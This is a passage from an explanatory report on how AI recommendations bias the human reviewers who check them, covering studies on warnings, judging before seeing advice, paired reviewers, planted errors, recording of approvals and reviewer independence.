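Having reviewers judge an item before they see the system's advice can reduce their reliance on that advice for that item. But Glickman and Sharot's participants always judged first and still became more biased, so this offers less protection to reviewers who see the system's answers all day. In their experiments and those of Vicente and colleagues, people who never saw the AI's advice did best on the cases it handled poorly. An operator could permanently keep a few reviewers from seeing the system's advice.

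Accuracy scores alone may not show how a recommendation influences people. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared a system that recommended an answer with one designed to help people examine possible answers. The 290 participants performed equally well with both, but those who saw recommendations settled for weaker evidence and made a different mix of errors, and experts were as susceptible as novices.

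Suppose two reviewers each make 100 mistakes on the original 1,000 recommendations. One misses 20 errors and rejects 80 good items, while the other misses 80 errors and rejects 20 good items. Both are 90% accurate, but because their mix of mistakes differs, errors make up 2.4% of what the first approves and 8.3% of what the second approves.

Warnings helped in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), which used a similar tissue task. Students who received no warning misclassified 29% of the images that the AI always got wrong, while those who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13%. After the AI was removed, the rates were 19% and 7%, but that difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, people who received a general warning about errors and bias acquired less of the AI's bias. In a third, people who received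 a warning still made more errors than people who had no AI.

Two independent reviewers would catch more errors than one. If each catches 20% of errors and either can reject an item, together they catch 36%. They also wrongly reject nearly 10% of good items instead of 5%, and 7.3% of approved items would still be wrong. Agreement between them is a poor measure of quality, because they would agree on about 88% of items even though each missed four in five errors. If both see the same ranking first, they will tend to miss the same errors. Beck and colleagues make this point about earlier studies that used agreement to measure label quality.

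Operators can measure what reviewers miss by planting errors, as Beck and colleagues did. The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. People caught 82% of mistyped numbers but only 31% of another kind of error, so an operator whose real problem was the second kind would have overestimated detection by testing with mistyped numbers. It is less clear whether planting errors makes people more careful. Participants whose first three figures were all wrong did no better on the next seven than those whose first three were all right. But nobody had told them about the errors, and reviewers who learn what they missed might respond differently.

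Storing approvals separately would stop engineers from mistaking them for independent judgements. For each decision, the operator would record whether the reviewer saw the ranking and, if so, whether they judged the item before seeing it. Engineers could then train and test models on labels from people who had not seen the ranking, and use those labels to check the approvals. In the example with 8.6% errors, relabelling 500 approved items would typically place the error rate between about 6% and 11%. Engineers would need separate samples in English and Polish to measure the difference in error rate between the two languages.

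As a related measure, Gaudeul and colleagues propose letting reviewers justify their overrides and monitoring those overrides for bias. But Beck and colleagues found that people flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the right figure each time, and a form that requires a reason for every rejection but none for an approval could have the same effect. Asking for a short reason for both would avoid favouring either, but would take more time.

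**Freedom from sales targets** would mean that a reviewer's pay and promotion did not depend on the team whose changes they review. Gaudeul and colleagues' interviewees were reluctant to challenge their employers, which suggests that an independent position could matter. Beck and colleagues' experiment paid a bonus for accuracy, so it does not show what happens when a reviewer's employer gains from an approval. An operator could test this by giving reviewers inside and outside the team the mix of old launch proposals suggested earlier and comparing their detection rates.
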